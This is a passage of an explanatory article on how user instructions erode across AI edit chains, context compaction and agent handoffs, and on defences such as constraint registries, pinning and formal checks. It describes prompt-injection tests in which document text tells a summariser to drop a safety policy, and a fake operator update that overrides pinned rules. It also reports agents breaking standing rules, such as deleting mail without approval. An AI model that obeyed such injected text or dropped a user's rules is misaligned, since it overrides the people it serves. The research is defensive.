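The loss slowed as the chains went on. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing 5.7% of the remaining content in every round trip, as it did in the first, it would have scored 56 after ten instead of 71.5. In a longer test, it lost 13.5 points between the 10th and 50th interactions and 7.5 between the 50th and 100th, ending at 58.7. None of the four models in that test levelled off completely.

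Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. Most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so later rounds reused earlier edits. Laban and colleagues tested how much repetition mattered by running chains that repeated a single edit ten times. The table shows scores after 20 interactions.

| Model | Different edits in turn | Same edit every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
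| GPT-5.1 | 56.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.4 | 73.9 |

After one round trip, the two conditions were within two points for every model. Repeating an edit nine more times lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about seven points, so the number of steps mattered less than the number of different edits. Converting a ledger to euros and back might round the amounts the first time and leave them unchanged after that, whereas sorting its entries into categories could lose other details.

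### Why tools did not help

Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing them and running code. Such tools should protect the rest of a file, because an agent can change one line without rewriting the others, but the models lost an average of six points after 20 interactions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 lost only about three points each, while GPT-4.1 lost nine.

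Even with tools, the models often wrote out files by hand instead of making small changes. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4. With tools, the models also read two to five times as much input. The software around the models was basic, so the result is not good evidence about commercial agents built for editing.

Later models still differ in how much they rewrite. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested this by asking models to fix bugs that needed only a small change. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fixed 82% of them, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. These were single edits and the programs still worked, but each unnecessary change is another chance for error when a model edits the same file repeatedly.

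### What a round trip can miss

Laban and colleagues note that a model that does only part of an edit can still score well, because it has less to undo. A judge model flagged this in about one step in six, which suggests that the scores are somewhat too high. The benchmark also leaves out common tasks such as deleting content and improving style, because every edit must be reversible.

Other features of the design may make the models look worse than they would in an office. To make some edits reversible, the instructions require the model to record details such as the original order of the sections. If the record is wrong, the model cannot restore the document and loses points, although a user who wanted the new order might never need the old one. Half of the interactions also only undo the other half. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what 20 ordinary edits would do to a document.

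Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls the benchmark a stress test and puts the loss for strong models at 19–34%. It adds that deployed products can reduce such losses with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no measurements. The published scores include no models newer than March 2026. GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer, scored 71.5, so current models may well do better.

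DELEGATE-52 measures damage to documents rather than to instructions, because every session received its instruction in full. Its results are relevant to preserving the user's intent when the document itself contains instructions, such as a file of the user's rules that an agent keeps rewriting.

### When a chain levels off

Loss compounds when each step uses only the previous step's output and changes it in a new way, as with the varied edits in DELEGATE-52. The rate of loss isn't always constant. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compressed instruction files, more than twice as many safety rules survived five rounds as would have survived at a constant rate of loss.

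A curve can flatten for different reasons. The mixed translation chains flattened at 4% because almost nothing of the original remained. In the model of Griffiths and Kalish, the curve flattens when readers fall back on their own expectations. The chain of near-deterministic translations flattened while most of the content was intact, probably because the text had reached a form that the translator no longer changed. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare the result with the original and with what the model would have produced without the original, because agreement between the last two steps doesn't show why the curve flattened.

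### Going back to the source

The loss does not grow with each step if every learner reads the original message. In the two-meaning example, a learner who reads the author's own message instead of the previous learner's adopts "ask first" with probability 63%, whether it is the second learner or the hundredth. The loss from the first reading remains, however, and if the author's message was faulty, as it is 10% of the time, rereading it will not reveal the error.

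Asking the author again can do more than rereading, because a second message provides new evidence. A learner who receives "ask first" twice, with independent chances of error, should believe it with probability 0.95, compared with 0.69 after receiving it once. Consulting a stored copy of its instructions gives an agent only the benefit of rereading, but asking the user can also clear up a badly worded instruction.

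A step also has to use the source for it to prevent any loss. Code-editing software shows how a program can enforce this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares ways of specifying where a change should go, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never silently changed the wrong place, because an edit failed if its quotation did not match. When edits gave line numbers instead, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of the files.

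The quotation ties the edit to the current file, which may already contain mistakes from earlier steps, so an edit that correctly quotes a wrong amount will go through. Only comparing the file with a saved copy of the original would show that the amount had changed.

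## What keeps intent intact, and at what cost?

Comparing finished work with a saved original reveals damage only after it has happened. Keeping a short instruction such as Yue's out of the step that would damage it takes less effort and prevents the damage.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Wang and colleagues built an extractor that does this during a session. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains a constraint that should last. The model also receives the assistant's previous reply, to interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and a list of the constraints already found, to avoid duplicates. It may take new constraints only from the user's message.

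The prompt tells the model to keep an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. The model also ignores instructions for the current task, one-off corrections and background facts that imply no rule about behaviour. It rewrites each constraint as a single sentence and records a short quotation as evidence. The software stores these in a registry and, whenever it compacts the session, adds the registry to the end of the summary without changing how the summariser works.

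The table gives percentages, averaged over the compaction methods in the main experiment.

| Session | Rule kept in summary | Rule kept in registry | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, registry attached | Compliance, rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Web research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 94.4 |

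With the registry attached, the model complied about as often as when it saw the rule just before the request. The extractor needs no training and is fast because it reads only the user's messages. It took 0.03 seconds for a research session with one user message, and at most 12.93 seconds for chats averaging 257 user messages.

These rules were easy to recognise, however, because each began with "For the rest of this session", which nearly identifies it as a standing rule. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" came with a request about one inbox, so a model that followed the prompt strictly might discard it as an instruction for the current task. The extractor also did worst on rules about actions, where a loss can do the most harm. It found 88.2% of them on average and 82.7% in chats, compared with 97.1% of preferences such as metric units. It could also miss a rule phrased as a fact,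 like the note about a penicillin allergy. The retention figures do not count ordinary requests that the extractor wrongly turned into standing rules.

Users also change their minds, but Wang and colleagues describe only how to add entries to the registry. One of their 15 test rules tells the assistant to make changes without asking for confirmation, and another contradicts it by telling the assistant to show each change and wait for approval. The experiments used one rule at a time, so they didn't test how the extractor handles a user who gives both.

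The check for duplicates could make such a conflict worse. Suppose a user asks for approval before deletions, later waives it, and then asks for it again. An extractor that follows its prompt would treat the third message as a repeat of the first and not record it, leaving the waiver as the latest entry. Guo and Guo's approach of storing only the current state of each permission would avoid this, but the software would have to link all three messages to the same permission.

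### Pinning a known rule

Chen tested a similar method called constraint pinning. The software copies a rule into a protected store, restores it word for word after each compaction, and checks that the new context still implies it. On Chen's benchmark, pinning reduced violations from 30% to zero across seven models. The pinned text takes up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

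A prominent rule might make an agent refuse permitted requests, so Chen also tested some of these, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of them with the rule pinned, and 90% with the rule in its original place in an uncompacted session. Pinning therefore didn't visibly reduce usefulness, at least for rules with a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions.

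A developer could instead choose a model that writes good summaries, but Chen's results suggest this is risky. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main test, but broke them in 70% of 20 runs with the summariser from LangMem, a software library for agent memory. A document the agent reads can also contain an instruction for the summariser to omit the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the first such instruction Chen tried, but broke the rules in 65% of runs when a different one presented the omission as a way to save tokens.

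Pinning kept violations at zero against the two simpler attacks in the main test, because the summariser cannot delete the protected copy of the rule. A prompt that marked documents as untrusted did not help, since it could not restore a rule the summary had already dropped.

The method has trouble with changes to the rules. In 60 runs, Chen added a recent message made to look like an operator update replacing the pinned policies, and the agents broke the rule in 17% of them. Labelling the pinned rule as one that conversation could not override lowered this to 10%, a difference of about four runs. An agent that ignored all such messages would also miss real updates. Chen concludes that real changes need to arrive through a trusted channel separate from the text the model reads. For Yue, this could be an approval button in the mail program.

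Long lists seem less of a problem. When Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others, agents still never broke it. But the other rules were distractors. In the earlier test where longer lists lowered compliance, every requirement applied to the same answer. The number of rules that apply at once may therefore matter more than the length of the list.

Pinning works only for a rule that someone can quote. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule did not prevent every deletion, and at least one summary had also changed the task. This is a reason to pin the user's whole request, including any explanation the user gave, which makes the rule harder to reinterpret. When an approval is missing, the handoff should also state plainly that the next agent must stop, because only mentioning the missing approval made little difference.

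### Saving the full history

Another option is to let the summary lose information but keep the original where the agent can find it. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues tested this as one of five compaction strategies. When a session reached 160,000 tokens, the software saved the whole history to a file and included the file's location in the summary. The table shows average scores on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research.

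| Method | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Summary, with full history in a file | 0.24 | About the same |
| Summary, with old tool results cleared | About the same | About the same |
| Model's reasoning removed before the summary | About the same | 0.43 |
| Summary written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

No method clearly beat ordinary summaries on any of the three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on PaperBench with all five methods. Each score comes from at most six runs, two on each of three papers, so the drop for GPT-5.3-Codex with the saved file may be chance. The result for Haiku's summaries suggests that a cheap summariser that works for one model may not work for another.

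Access to everything did not help because an agent has to decide to open the file, and a summary that has dropped a rule gives it no reason to. Reading the whole file would also bring the agent back to the compaction threshold. Searching it would use fewer tokens, but the agent would need to know what to search for.

In the earlier cases where rereading worked, the agent did not have to notice that anything was missing. In the maths pipeline, the software put the original problem into a later stage's input. In the test with twelve facts, the question made clear which passage to fetch. For short instructions, supplying the original is therefore safer than telling the agent where to find it.

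The PaperBench scores measure how well the agents did their task, not whether an agent with the saved history would have recovered a dropped rule.

### Clearing the bulk first

Clearing old tool results is more promising for preserving instructions than its unremarkable scores suggest. Salle and colleagues' version keeps the latest exchange and up to 40,000 tokens of recent tool results. It replaces older results with a short note but keeps the tool's name and the agent's request. It does not change the user's messages.

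An email agent receives its mail as tool results, so in a session like Yue's the software could remove thousands of words of old newsletters without touching her instruction. If the agent needed a removed message, it would have to fetch it again, which takes time and tokens. Clearing old results only postpones the problem in a very long session, and Salle and colleagues combined it with summaries. They also cite an earlier study of shorter programming tasks, in which hiding old tool results worked as well as summarising and cost less. Both methods kept the original task prompt in view, so neither could lose the rules in it.

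Keeping the oldest messages is an even simpler precaution. Chen found no violations when the software kept the first and last parts of a session and cut the middle, compared with 38% when it kept only the latest part. This worked because Chen's sessions stated the policy at the start. A rule that a user added halfway through could still be cut.

### What current software reloads

Some products already restore certain instructions after compaction, depending on where the user stored them. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes how Claude Code, its coding agent, does this. Users can write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md. The table follows the November 2026 version of the guide, with details from an earlier one.

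| Where the instruction is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Reloaded |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Reloaded |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain files | Summarised with the conversation |
| A "skill", a stored set of instructions, that the agent has used | Reloaded, but a long one loses its end, and the oldest may disappear |
| The user's messages | Summarised |

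Claude Code also rereads up to five files it has used in the session, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the file's location. The text of a long document of project rules could therefore be missing even though the agent read it an hour earlier.

Anthropic lists what a compaction summary keeps, including the user's requests and intent, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks. The list has no separate entry for constraints. Users can start compaction themselves and say what the summary should focus on, which may help preserve a constraint if they remember to mention it.

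A rule that must last belongs in the main CLAUDE.md, but this has drawbacks. The file loads at the start of every later session, so a rule meant for one afternoon's work could outlive its purpose. Anthropic also advises keeping the file under 200 lines. Most subagents load their own copy, but the built-in ones for exploring and planning skip it to save room. An orchestrator that assigns work to one of these must still pass on any rule the subagent needs.

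The UK AI Security Institute makes a different choice in Inspect, its software for testing AI models. According to its documentation as of February 2026, summary compaction keeps the system messages and the original input and replaces the rest of the conversation with a summary. The software stores the full history, but the model no longer sees it. If a memory tool is available, the software first warns the model to save important information such as decisions, file locations and next steps. These examples don't include rules, so whether a constraint given midway through the conversation survives again depends on the model's judgement.

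### Turning an instruction into a check

Even a perfectly preserved instruction can be ambiguous, and an agent can disobey it. A check that a program can run addresses both problems, because whoever writes the check has to decide what the instruction means, and running it doesn't depend on remembering the instruction.

In *Intent Formalization* (March 2026), Lahiri proposes that AI should help write such checks for software. In one example, a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every repeated number altogether, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write a program that does the first, and the result looks right even to a user who wanted the second.

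The simplest check is a test, which states the expected output for one input. Here it would require 1, 3, 4 for the list above. A postcondition covers any input by stating what must be true of the output. Lahiri's has two parts:

- every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list;
- every number that appears exactly once in the original list is in the result.

A computer can check a postcondition each time the program runs. With a full specification in a language designed for the purpose, such as Dafny, software can try to prove the program correct for every input. A proof gives the strongest guarantee but takes more work. In some narrow fields, the specification can be complete enough to generate the program from it. One system that Lahiri describes turned written standards into verified programs for reading 20 network data formats.

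Before Yue's agent deletes a message, the mail program could usefully check that the message is on a list of those she has approved. This check would not depend on what the agent's summary contained. Writing it would also raise questions her instruction left open, such as whether archiving a message needs approval too.

### Asking about concrete cases

Ordinary users are unlikely to write postconditions, but they can often judge an example. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, improves on the vague clarifying questions that models tend to ask by asking about specific examples. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If a user wants the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs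 that keep repeated elements.

In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding, so answering TiCoder's few extra questions may take less effort than reading the code unaided. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Finding useful questions for a large program would be harder, because the system first has to generate a range of plausible versions.

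Automatic checks done without asking questions have caught fewer errors. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models detected one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. These results date from 2024, and newer models may write better postconditions. Most of the evidence in the article comes from Lahiri's research group and its collaborators.

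### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not match what the user wanted. For example, the postcondition for removing duplicates would accept 1, 1, 3, 4, because 1 appears only once in the original list and nothing limits how often it appears in the output. It would also accept 4, 3, 1, although most users would expect the original order.

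Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification, rated "strong" by expert reviewers, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists but did not require every shared element to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Likewise, an email agent that deletes nothing satisfies the approval check, so passing a check on a constraint does not show that the agent achieved the goal.

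Researchers can look for these gaps by testing the specification before anyone writes the program. A specification is sound, relative to a set of tests, if it accepts all the correct outputs, and complete to the extent that it rejects deliberately altered ones. These measures exposed the empty-list problem and several other errors in human-checked specifications. But they depend on correct test cases, and Lahiri concedes that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

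### Translating the specification back

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system meant to catch errors made while turning a sentence into a formal condition. Monty works on single statements about a piece of code, such as the statement that an item inserted at a valid position in a list will then be found at that position.

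A language model first writes several formal versions of the original sentence. Monty checks that each version compiles and runs without crashing, and tests whether the code satisfies it. It also has a model translate each version back into English and compare the result with the original, clause by clause in both directions. One version in the example required the position number to be less than the size of the list, which wrongly excludes adding an item at the end. Its translation scored 0.525, below the threshold of 0.6, so Monty rejected that version.

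Translating back into English, like any round trip, may miss some differences. One candidate received a perfect score even though it crashed when the inserted item was empty. Running the condition exposed the error.

To resolve an ambiguous sentence, Monty picks the best version that passes the tests and the best that fails, finds a case on which they differ, and asks the user what should happen. In the example, that case is the insertion of an empty item. If Monty assumed that the code was correct, it could choose whichever meaning the code already satisfied, and so approve a bug.

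The researchers tested Monty on 541 statements about 22 Java classes. With Qwen2.5-Coder, accuracy rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of statements and from 64% to 85% on another. But a program that knew the correct answer played the user. Real people may find the borderline cases harder, and in the earlier planning study their replies often left out the fact that would have corrected a mistake.

Liu and colleagues start with a clear sentence about one operation and don't try to formalise what a person wants from a whole application, so most of the intent is already stated. Someone would first have to divide Yue's wish for a tidy inbox into such sentences, and could leave something out in doing so.

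### Do fewer steps help?

If each step can lose some of an instruction's meaning, using fewer steps should preserve more of it. Chen's tests of repeated compaction support this. Violations rose from zero without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

However, an agent that compacts less often has to summarise more each time. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of rules could survive compaction of a 10,000-token session. An agent that compacted every 10,000 tokens would do so about ten times in 100,000 tokens. If each round independently kept 90% of the rules, 35% would remain. In the same kind of session, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% when it compacted 100,000 tokens at once. The figure for repeated compaction could be higher, since a rule that is already in one summary may be easier to carry into the next. Wang and colleagues did not test repeated compaction over whole sessions, so the best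 interval remains unclear.

Extra steps can even make a summary more faithful to its source. *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End and Pipeline Approaches for Summarisation* (Same, Mahamood and Kamath, June 2026) compared book highlights that a model wrote directly with highlights produced through a pipeline of intermediate steps. Judge models preferred the directly written highlights overall, but the pipeline's highlights were slightly but consistently more faithful to the source when they dealt with themes. Larger models were more faithful than small ones, and the pipeline further increased the larger models' faithfulness.

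This seems to conflict with the maths experiment, where a single call did far better than a four-stage pipeline. But a model does not always use all its information well, so an intermediate step can help if it makes relevant material easier to use without discarding what later steps need. The advantage for book highlights was small and was measured by judge models, so it does not show that pipelines are generally more faithful. It is still evidence against using the number of steps to measure how much meaning is lost.

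Same and colleagues also value pipelines because people can observe and control what happens between steps. An agent that reads and deletes mail in one run gives the user nothing to check beforehand. Splitting the job so that the agent first lists the deletions it proposes adds a handoff, but it lets the user refuse them.
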